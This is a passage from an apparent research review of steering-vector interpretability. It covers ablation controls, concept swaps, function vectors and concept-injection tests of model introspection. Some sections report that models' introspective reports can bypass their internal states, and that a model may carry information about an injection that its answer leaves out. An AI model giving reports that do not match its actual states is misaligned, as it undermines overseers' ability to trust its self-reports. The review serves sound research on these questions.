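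This contradicts Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that self-repair probably has no single explanation. The evidence for the linear rule covers one true-or-false task and a smaller check on GPT-2, where seven of ten heads followed the line. Many smooth response curves also look straight over a short range, and the rule failed when the researchers pushed the signal beyond full reversal. Steering vectors often go well outside the normal range, so the rule may not apply to them.

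Under either account, a small drop in the steering effect after freezing one component is weak evidence that steering does not depend on that component. Suppose a head responds to an honesty vector and a later MLP cancels part of that response. Freezing the head also removes the cancellation, so the honesty score falls by less than the head had contributed.

A researcher can measure how much later components compensate for a frozen head by freezing the head in two runs. In one run, later components respond freely. In the other, they stay at their values from the steered run, so they can't compensate. The difference between the two losses is the compensation. Freezing a quarter, a half and three quarters of the head's response would also show whether the compensation grows steadily or starts at a threshold. Blocking all components of one kind at once, as Cheng and colleagues did, prevents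 heads from compensating for other heads, but MLPs can still compensate for them.

### When damage looks like mediation

An ablation can also eliminate steering by damaging something the model needs for any answer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how convincing such a result can look. The researchers built vectors that change how willing a model says it is to take risks, measured by questionnaires with numerical answers. They also identified twelve directions for surface features such as quantities and answer format.

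Removing these directions from the steering vectors left about 65% of the effect on the questionnaires. Removing them from the model's activations at every layer eliminated the effect (a median of −11% remained), while removing the same number of random directions left 99%. But removing the twelve directions from the activations also changed the unsteered model's answers, so this result is weaker evidence than usual that the vector works through them. The researchers conclude that the removal may have disrupted the production of answers instead of blocking anything specific to risk. Random directions are a poor control for such disruption, since the model probably doesn't need them to write a number.

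Running the ablation without the steering vector exposes this problem, but the same check doesn't work for freezing components at their unsteered values. Putting a model's own activations back into an unsteered run changes nothing, so the model always passes. Any damage comes from combining a steered residual stream with components that act as if the vector were absent. A better check is to keep the same components frozen and add an unrelated vector of similar length. If that vector also stops working, the frozen components may be necessary for any kind of steering. The text should also remain fluent, and the model should still answer ordinary questions correctly.

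In another experiment, Shih and colleagues used thorough controls to check whether disabling parts of a model simply damaged it. They changed one bit of a state that the model had learned to track, then measured how much more often its next step followed the changed bit than the original one. Disabling one attention connection at layer 22 reduced this difference from 0.595 to 0.035, while disabling a similar connection that carried another part of the state left it at 0.59. Restoring the first connection's contribution brought it back to 0.595, and the model still tracked unedited states about as well as before. They had also fixed in advance how large each change had to be. In a second version of the task, no single connection was enough, so they disabled four together. This reduced the difference by 0.532, compared with a median of 0.055 for 1,000 random sets of four.

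The refusal experiments lack some of these controls. Cheng and colleagues report that ordinary steering raised Gemma's perplexity on general text from 12.8 to 17.6, but they don't report perplexity for the runs with blocked components. They measure induced refusal by searching for stock phrases, so a garbled answer counts as a failure to refuse. With its attention values frozen, Llama failed to refuse 99 of the 100 harmless requests. Reading those 99 answers would show whether they are normal and helpful, which would mean that freezing blocked the steering, or whether many are gibberish, which would mean that part of the drop in refusals came from damage to the model.

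## Testing whether later steps use the edited content

Freezing later components can show that they respond to a steering vector, but not whether their response makes sense. A researcher can test this by choosing an edit whose correct consequence is a word that is not named in the edit and that depends on something else in the context.

Suppose a prompt implies a spider, and an edit replaces "spider" with "ant" inside the model. The answer to "Does the animal have more than seven legs?" should change from "yes" to "no", and the answer to "Does it have fewer than seven legs?" should change from "no" to "yes". A direct push toward either "yes" or "no" makes the expected answer more likely on one question but less likely on the other, so its effects cancel out across any balanced set of yes-or-no questions.

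The test is weaker when each question has its own answer word. An edit that raised the scores of "six", "insect" and "colony" could seem to answer three questions about ants, because each question makes only one of these words plausible.

### Edited boards and swapped states

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The researchers trained a small eight-layer model only on lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable tiles. Separate classifiers could then predict each tile's state from the model's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained model.

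Next, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the classifier reported a different colour for one tile, such as black instead of white on E6. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit should change the probabilities of tokens for empty tiles, and which ones change depends on the discs on other tiles, so a direct push on the "E6" token would not produce the right predictions. They concluded that the model uses its internal board to predict moves.

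They had to repeat the edit at every layer from a chosen one upwards, because later layers partly restored the original board. After the last of these edits, the model had little or no computation left to work out legal moves, so the experiment does not show that a single early edit would have been enough.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler edit. Li and colleagues had needed nonlinear classifiers because they looked for black and white discs, but the model encodes the board linearly as "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player to move. With these labels, adding ordinary steering vectors to the activations was enough to control the model's moves.

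In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the same idea to a two-step question. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the researchers found features for Texas that were active as it did so. When they suppressed these features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with places that are not US states required stronger edits.

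The answer "Sacramento" is evidence against the simplest kind of push, in which the edit only raises the word for the edited concept, "California". But California features could raise "Sacramento" regardless of the question, since the two words often occur together. Testing each edit with only one question can't rule this out.

### Swapping concepts in Jacobian-lens coordinates

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to run similar tests on a larger scale in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To swap "spider" for "ant", they put the J-lens vectors of the two words into a matrix V with two columns. They then compute

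c = V⁺h and h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V and σ exchanges the two numbers in c. These numbers are the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the residual stream h. If they are 3 and 0.5, the edit removes 2.5 units of the "spider" vector and adds 2.5 units of the "ant" vector. Anything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

The J-lens vector for "ant" is by definition a direction that tends to make the model say "ant". If swapping it in only pushed the model toward that word, "ant" should appear in the output. Instead, on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6". In another case, the model had planned to end a rhyming line with "fight". Swapping in "light" changed the end of the line from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

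The researchers repeated the swap on 50 two-step prompts, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

They also checked whether the vector for "ant" might already contain some of the vector for "6". If it did, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept (here, the animal) took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. This is good evidence that the model computes the answer from the animal after the edit, but it doesn't show whether later layers turn "ant" into "6" only when the question is about legs.

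### One edit under several questions

To test whether later steps use the edited content, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same edit across prompts about different facts. When they replaced France with China, the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, adds a question about currency, which the model answered with "Yuan".

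The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 192 trials in all. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 trials, or 40%, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words. The other 34 successes came from the 96 trials with months and animals, and most of those successes were with months.

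When a swap failed, the model usually gave its original answer. Failures occurred mainly when the original concept had only a weak J-lens signal before the edit. The model may do arithmetic with small numbers in some other way, or the J-lens vectors for number words may miss the directions it uses.

The country results have the weakness described above, since "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan" are all associated with China. Measuring how much the swap raises "Beijing" under each of the four questions would help distinguish conceptual steering from a direct token push, which should raise "Beijing" equally every time.

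Another experiment is harder to explain that way. The model saw a passage with lines of about 46 characters, and the researchers replaced the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. When asked for the line length, the model answered "65" instead of "46". When asked for the first letter of the number, it answered "S" instead of "F". A push towards "sixty" would be unlikely to make the model write "S". Across eleven passages, the answers to both questions reliably changed to match the swap. When continuing the passage, the model still broke its lines at the original width.

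The same division appeared with languages. The researchers took a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens. The model then called the language French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the answers changed on nearly every trial, while the continuations hardly changed.

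Some later computations can use edited content while others ignore it. For example, a vector for honesty could change how a model answers questions about honesty without making its other answers more honest. Researchers who claim conceptual steering should therefore say which tasks they tested.

In one experiment, researchers told a model that its last choice between A and B had made it either happy or sad, then asked it to choose again. J-lens words such as "repeat" and "switch" appeared before the answer, and swapping them between the two prompts reversed the choice in both directions. But the history in both prompts ended in A, so "switch" always meant B. A fixed push from "switch" to "B" would give the same result, so the experiment also needs a history that ends in B to rule this out.

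### The part of a concept that later steps use

J-lens vectors are only one way to represent a concept, so Gurnee and colleagues built a second set of concept vectors. To make the vector for China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which explained about 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder.

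Across 90 two-step prompts, swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers held the related J-lens coordinates at their original values. So most of the remainder's effect also depended on later layers writing the concept back into J-lens directions. Swaps with logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors worked less often than J-lens swaps.

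This is a problem for anyone who treats a vector's words and its concept as separable. Here, the small part made of directions that tend to produce words is also the part that later steps use for reasoning, so removing those directions to test for a token push could remove the conceptual effect too. The logit-lens projection test described earlier removes different directions, but the two sets of directions become more similar towards the end of the model.

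The pattern doesn't hold for every task. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the acceptance rate in a task about weighing evidence. Swapping the J-lens part left the rate at about 0.46, while swapping the remainder lowered it to zero, as the full swap did. This held whether the J-lens part contained 5 vectors or 200. A random change of the same size in the remainder lowered the rate only to 0.35, so damage to the model explains little of the effect. Later computation can evidently depend on content that the J-lens misses.

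Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran J-lens experiments on three open models, two of which are looped, meaning they run the same layers several times in one pass. Edits along J-lens directions changed both looped models' answers in ways that fit the edited concept. In Huginn-0125, an edit has an effect only within a window of about two repetitions of the looped layers. In Ouro-2.6B, an edit has to stay in place through every remaining loop because each loop tends to rebuild the original content. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they edited a model's representation of the Othello board.

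### Editing a state with a known rule

A model can't memorise the outcome of an arbitrary puzzle the way it may have memorised "Beijing" along with "China". Shih and colleagues fine-tuned models on a puzzle in which the edited content has an exact consequence and the only possible answers are the same two letters.

Each state in the puzzle has a region (one of four letters) and a phase (P or R). Four moves change the state. The region depends only on which moves occur, but the phase also depends on their order, so it has to be tracked step by step. Given a starting state and a list of moves, the model writes the region and phase after each move. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on each of two sets of rules, called Q₈ and D₈ after the mathematical groups that define them.

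They gave the model a correct record of its states up to some phase letter, say R. At that letter, in layer 12 of 28, they added a vector that changes the internal phase to P, while the text still showed R. They then checked which phase the model wrote after the next move.

A move keeps or flips the phase, depending on the region. The table shows what the model should write if it applies the move to the edited state and what a push towards P would produce.

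| Next move | Answer without the edit | Answer from the edited state | Answer favoured by a push towards P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the phase | R | P | P |
| Flips the phase | P | R | P |

The next phase matched the edited state on 0.80 of items under the Q₈ rules and 0.91 under D₈. The edit had rank 16, so it could change the stream along only 16 of 3,584 directions. Edits of the same rank in random directions, or in directions perpendicular to the chosen ones, gave about 0.02, which shows that the chosen edit had an effect. The scores of 0.80 and 0.91 are also well above 0.5, a more demanding comparison because a model that the edit had merely confused would guess right about half the time.

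The vector was a difference of means, as steering vectors usually are. The researchers took the mean activation for the state with phase P, subtracted the mean for the same region with phase R, and kept the part along their 16 directions. One direction was enough under the Q₈ rules and two under D₈. The edit therefore differs from a typical steering vector mainly in being tested on a task that can reveal what the vector does.

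### Changing the next move

Two further tests check for ways the edit could supply an answer instead of a state. In the first, the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move. They counted how often the model wrote the phase that follows from the actual move and subtracted how often it wrote the phase that follows from the alternative move. A fixed push towards one letter should score about zero.

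The second test checks for a less obvious shortcut. The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so the activation at one state could already contain the next answer. The researchers took the activation from another sequence that really was in the desired state but was about to continue differently. They inserted it and measured whether the model followed the current sequence's move or copied the other sequence's continuation.

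| | Qwen, Q₈ | Qwen, D₈ | Mistral, Q₈ | Mistral, D₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that follow the edited state | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Actual move minus alternative move | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Current move minus copied continuation | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

With two possible answers, a difference of 0.57 means the model followed the actual move on about 79% of items. The replication in Mistral-7B gave even clearer results. The second test also shows that the effect doesn't depend on averaging, since an activation from a single real example worked as well as the constructed edit.

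A fixed bonus for P or R could not produce this result. It is the best evidence covered here that a later step can use edited content, together with the finding that blocking one attention connection nearly eliminates the edit's effect under the Q₈ rules.

The researchers also compared three versions of each model: the original, one fine-tuned to give only the final state, and one fine-tuned to write every intermediate state. A classifier could read the current phase perfectly from the activations of all three, because the letter is printed in the text. Only the version that wrote its intermediate states used the edit, while the other two scored near 0.5. Being able to read content from the activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. However, the two failures are less informative than they look, because if a model can't work out the next phase, an edited state has nothing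 to affect.

In a more natural setting, Qwen wrote its own record of states before the edit. The researchers kept only records with no errors up to that point, 46% of those under Q₈ and 77% under D₈. The next phase followed the edit on 66% of items under Q₈, below the preset threshold of 70%, and on 90% under D₈. The final answers agreed with the edited sequence on 72% of items under Q₈ and 85% under D₈. This persistence adds little evidence about the edit itself, because once the model has written a changed state, later steps can read it from the text.

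The puzzle is also unusually favourable to such an edit because the researchers trained the model to print the phase and then look it up at the next step. Changing the activation at the printed letter may therefore be close to making the model read a different letter. The experiment shows that the test can detect conceptual steering, but not that vectors for traits such as honesty or caution work the same way.

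### A function vector in the same puzzle

Shih and colleagues then built function vectors for the Q₈ puzzle. These vectors produced the desired next phase on 64% of new examples, fairly close to the 80% for the state edit. The two interventions might seem to do the same thing if judged by outputs alone.

The function vector and the state edit were quite different inside the model. Their median cosine similarity was 0.25, and only 6 to 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that hold the phase. The function vector was about twice as long as the state edit. Later layers might still convert it into the same state, but the score of 64% is weak evidence for that, since a vector that reduced the model to guessing between two letters would score about 50%.

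### Function vectors at their natural size

For ordinary language tasks, which have no puzzle rule to test against, the researchers checked whether a function vector recreates the activation that the model reaches when it performs the task by itself. They chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there: changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B.

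Each prompt contained ten examples with shuffled answers, followed by a query. A matching prompt had the correct answers. The natural change that a correct prompt makes is the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token and chosen layer. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, which gives the ratios of 77 and 26 mentioned earlier.

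The score in the next table is how much the log-probability of the right answer rises relative to that of an alternative word from the same task. As before, a score of 1 equals the gain from inserting the correct prompt's activations at all later layers.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
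| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural change, scaled up to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for the other task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The function vector had almost no effect at its natural size. Copying the correct prompt's activation into this one layer also had almost no effect, so the vectors don't work by restoring the activation the model would normally have there.

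This result is narrower than it may seem, because the layers tested are a poor place to look for that activation. The attention heads that supply the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, but the researchers added the vectors at layers 7 and 8, before those heads have written anything about the task into the residual stream. The natural change there should be small, and copying it should have little effect. Repeating the comparison just after these heads would be a fairer test. The researchers note that the task state could also be at another position, spread over several activations, or built later in the model.

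The full-size results also provide some evidence against a token push. The right answer and its alternative come from the same list of words, so if each word serves about equally often in both roles, a fixed bonus for any word would help on some prompts, hurt on others, and cancel out on average. Scores of 0.544 and 0.824 therefore suggest that the vectors' effects depend on the query.

But this dependence may not come from the intended task. In Qwen, the function vector for another task raised the correct past-tense forms slightly more than the past-tense vector did. Perhaps several large edits make the model rely less on the shuffled examples and more on the query word. That would raise the score, because the correct answer is related to the query and the alternative usually isn't. In Llama, only the vector for the correct task had a clear positive effect. The two experiments also differ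 in task, layer and strength, so they can't show whether Qwen and Llama differ in this way generally.

### Reassigning the answer labels

The relabelling test uses the principle from the start of this section more directly. Shih and colleagues assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels while keeping the task the same. They measured how much steering changed the lead of label 0 over label 1. If g₀ is the change when label 0 is correct and g₁ the change when label 1 is correct, then

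S = (g₀ − g₁) / 2 and T = (g₀ + g₁) / 2.

S measures the part of the effect that moves with the correct answer when its label changes, and T measures the part that stays with the same label. A vector that supported whichever answer is correct would have a positive S and a T of zero, while a pure push on one label would have an S of zero.

In Qwen, S was −0.315 and T was −1.094. These values imply changes of −1.41 when label 0 was correct and −0.78 when label 1 was correct, so on average the vectors shifted the output toward label 1 in both cases. In Llama, S was −0.250 and T was 0.225. In both models, part of the effect depended on the literal label, and the part that depended on the assignment shifted the output slightly away from the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%. S became more negative when the analysis included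 only pairs that a model had solved under both assignments, so a failure to understand the labels doesn't explain the result.

The test rules out the possibility that these vectors carry a general signal for "the correct answer". It is weaker evidence about whether each vector carries its own task, because a vector that makes a model translate might not help it choose the label of a correct translation. The relabelling test by Gao and colleagues suited its vectors better, because they had built the vectors for "good" and "taboo" from labelled answers, so each one clearly implied which label to choose after the key changed.

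### Concepts without an exact rule

Few concepts that people want to steer have consequences as exact as those of a move in a puzzle. An edit toward "France" can be checked against facts such as the country's capital and currency, but no comparable facts determine what a more compassionate model should write. Without a known rule, a researcher can find that an edit's effects vary with the context and still not know whether they vary in the right way.

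Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, suggest a way to compare a model's states without labelling them. They choose later operations only after a state has formed, then compare states by how the model responds to those operations. A model may give the same answer in two states but respond differently to the next question. In a blind test on 16 models with known internal designs of four kinds, the method identified 14 correctly. The method could also be used to compare a steered state with one that arises naturally from a prompt, by asking the model the same follow-up questions in both states. The conclusion would hold only for the kinds of question tested.

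Some traits provide at least a partial rule for what the model should say. An honest answer has to match the facts in the prompt, so a researcher can keep the vector and change the facts. Herbster and colleagues, for instance, steered a model towards honesty about a failure in an earlier session. To test whether the model uses the facts, a researcher could describe a session in which nothing failed and ask the same question. If the vector makes the model use the facts, the model should now say that all went well. If the vector only makes words of admission more likely, the model may admit to a failure that never happened.

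## Asking a model to report an injected concept

In concept injection, a researcher adds the steering vector for a concept, such as bread, and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Because the researcher chose the vector, they can check the answer. A correct answer might show that later layers registered the added concept, but the vector might also have directly made the model more likely to output the word "bread".

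### Naming the concept and noticing the change

Naming the injected concept is weak evidence that the model detected the change, because the vector for bread may just favour the word "bread". Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that begins "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then says "love" because the vector favours that word. The model can give this answer without having detected the change before it says "love".

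*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) measures how well models can name an injected concept when they don't have to report detecting it. The researchers injected "lightning" into two models, Mamba-3 and Nemotron, and wrote the answer up to the concept's name, beginning with "Yes, I detect an injected thought". Both models ranked "lightning" first as the next word. Without the injection, it ranked 18,967th and 25,338th. Across all concepts, the right word came first in 49 of 101 cases for one model and 93 of 99 for the other. Because the researchers supplied the "yes", any vector that promotes its own word could pass this test.

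A "yes" before the concept's name is stronger evidence, because a vector for bread has no obvious link to the claim that someone altered the model. Morris and Plunkett (2025) make this argument in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They use "causal bypassing" for cases in which an intervention changes an internal state and also leads to an accurate report of it, but the report doesn't depend on the state. They first concluded that detecting an injection avoids this problem. A reader then objected that a vector for the ocean may favour any answer that leads to mentioning the ocean, including one that begins with "yes". Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post acknowledging the objection.

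Bypassing happens in practice. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to report simple internal quantities, such as the activation of one neuron at one token. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with a random one, the reports often did not match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had apparently learned to estimate the value from other signals that usually accompany it. Training them on altered values as well largely fixed the problem.

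### Lindsey's experiments

Lindsey's experiments first appeared in October 2025 and covered nine Claude models. To build each vector, Lindsey took the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The test prompt explained that a researcher might inject a thought, then asked whether the model detected one. Lindsey added the vector from just before the question until the end of the answer. A successful answer had to be coherent, say yes, name the right concept, and report the injection before mentioning the concept.

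Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one.

The rule about order excludes answers in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own words. For instance, with a vector for amphitheaters injected in a late layer, Opus 4.1 first said it detected nothing, then described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes.

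Lindsey tested whether a model says "yes" mainly to introduce the injected concept, using a prompt that asked it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the injected concept after either answer. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. Their two models still detected some injections and gave no false positives. These results make that explanation of "yes" unlikely.

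Detection depends heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers seemed related to the injected concept.

### Removing the vector before the question

In Lindsey's design, the vector is still present while the model answers, so it can directly make the model more likely to say "yes" or name the concept. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ruled out this direct effect in *Latent Introspection*. They added the vector in the middle third of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's layers while the model processed a fixed first exchange, then removed it and asked about the injection. The vector could then affect the answer only through attention to the earlier tokens.

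With a plain prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

The logit lens results differed from the model's output. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 of 64, approached 100% at layers 58 to 62, and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues infer that the model carries information about the injection that its answer leaves out. The difference between injected and clean runs at these layers supports this inference. But later layers routinely erase content that earlier layers wrote for temporary use, so a word that ranks high in a middle layer is not necessarily a withheld answer.

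The document's effect also doesn't show that the model learned from its explanation. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers asked Qwen whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without explaining the mechanism, its accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. But correct answers to that question are weaker evidence of detection, because a model could base them on the concept's ordinary effect on its processing.

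### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection might also make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much injection raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" when they asked about an injected thought and when they asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.006 logits on average. The rise in "Yes" was therefore a direct push on the token and gave no evidence that the model detected the injection.

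Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in affirmative answers to unrelated questions. But Lindsey counted answers, and a push on "yes" can change the answer to an uncertain question without changing the answer to an obvious one. A control question therefore needs to be about as uncertain as the question about injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model unrelated questions, some with uncertain answers. Injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, and by at most 8 points on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. With the document, injection had multiplied the odds of "yes" to the question about injection by about 80. A general shift toward "yes" of that size would raise an evenly balanced question from 50% to almost 99%, so a general shift cannot explain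 their main result. However, the probability of "yes" changed by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and with some prompts it changed more on these than on the question about injection.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, provide better evidence against a general shift toward "yes" in larger models. They applied the logit lens to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on trials in which the models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without the injection. On unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no, injection lowered this ratio.

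They also found a narrower bias using controls that more closely resembled the injection question. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. They therefore concentrated on settings where this happened less. In one such setting, Qwen still said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injection than in any of these controls. So part of the detection rate comes from how the question is framed, and only the excess over such controls is evidence of detection.

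Another solution is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of several sentences and asked the model which one. With five sentences, guessing gives 20%. Llama's 8B model reached about 88% at its best layer and strength and the 3B model about 65%, while the 1B model did no better than chance. But accuracy depended heavily on the settings. With ten sentences, where guessing gives 10%, the 8B model averaged only 16.8% over all layers and strengths.

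### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts and found that their models often detected an injection without correctly naming the concept. At the best layers, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent answers. Correct naming never exceeded 13.9% for Qwen or 12.9% for Llama. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. The other wrong answers also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things.

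Two further experiments separated noticing from naming:

- When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often at middle and later injection layers.
- Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words on average. Correct ones took about 15 words for injections at one early layer and 43 at a later one.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but have no access to what it is, and that when they name the concept correctly, the name comes from ordinary steering during the answer.

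Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, reach a different conclusion about Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a blank image and asked about injected thoughts, and it named the exact word in 31.3% of trials. When they asked for the first word that came to mind, the same injection produced the word in 3.3%. They conclude that naming the injected word involves more than ordinary steering. However, the same push on a word's output probability can be enough to produce it after one prompt but not another, depending on how strongly the prompt favours some other word. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% after "Name a word" but 2.1% after "Name the first word that comes to mind". Comparing the change in the injected word's logit under the two prompts would be a fairer test.

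In four of the five other models that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested, asking about thoughts did not produce more correct names, and the fifth did not follow the comparison prompt. Gemma's correct reports also fell to zero when the question about injection came before the question about the image. When the researchers then added a second vector that favoured "yes", 38.7% of reports were correct. The Mamba models also named the concept once something else had supplied the "yes".

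Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have stronger evidence that a model's answer can reflect which concept was injected. They gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked for the number of the injected one. The vector was no longer present when Qwen answered. Shuffling the list, like reassigning answer letters, guards against a fixed push toward a particular number. They measured how much information the answer gave about the injected concept, from 0 bits for guessing to 3.17 bits for perfect identification. The best prompt scored 1.66 bits. Qwen identified "programming" 99.9% of the time it was injected and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

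These choices come from a logit-lens reading at layer 62, because the signal fades before the output. Lederman and Mahowald object that such readings show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. But later computation must still use the concept's content to match the concept to its number.

### Altered activations or unusual input

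A model that detects something unusual may not distinguish a change to its activations from a strange prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed the usual test with few false positives, but they often reported an injection in these new trials. When the researchers added a third answer option for a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. Llama mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

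Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They point out that a simple rule that flags an alteration whenever an activation exceeds some length could also detect injections.

Because of this confusion, a model's "yes" is not good evidence that someone edited its activations. The confusion is less informative about whether the report depends on the model's internal state, because the vector and the prompt about an obsession both make the concept prominent inside the model and could leave it in similar states.

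Vector length alone also fails to explain the results with random vectors. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues got no reports in 150 trials with random vectors of the same length as their concept vectors. Lindsey had to make random vectors much longer than usual, and even then Opus 4.1 reported only nine out of 100. Later layers may hardly respond to most random directions, so a detector of unusual states could miss them. A vector that activates a familiar concept in the wrong place would be easier to detect.

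### Components that carry the report

Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They injected concepts at layer 37 and replaced the output of one later component at a time with its average from unsteered runs. Replacing the MLP output at layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Replacing whole attention layers had little effect.

The researchers studied the MLPs with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate an MLP's computation with a large set of features. They found "gate" features that push towards "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Many other features respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. When the researchers reset 200 gates to their unsteered values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference. When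 they set the gates to their steered values in an unsteered run, the model reported injections in up to 25.1% of trials. An injection therefore seems to produce a "Yes" mainly by suppressing the gates.

Another experiment rules out a direct push on "Yes" as the whole explanation. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between their vectors in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection. If a vector directly favours "Yes" over "No", reversing it would favour "No".

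The gates could still produce a general shift. Many of them are active on text before or within negative answers to many kinds of questions. Switching them off might weaken "No" on every question, with answers to factual questions staying the same because the model's knowledge also supports them. Measuring the same gates on control questions whose answers the model is unsure of would test this.

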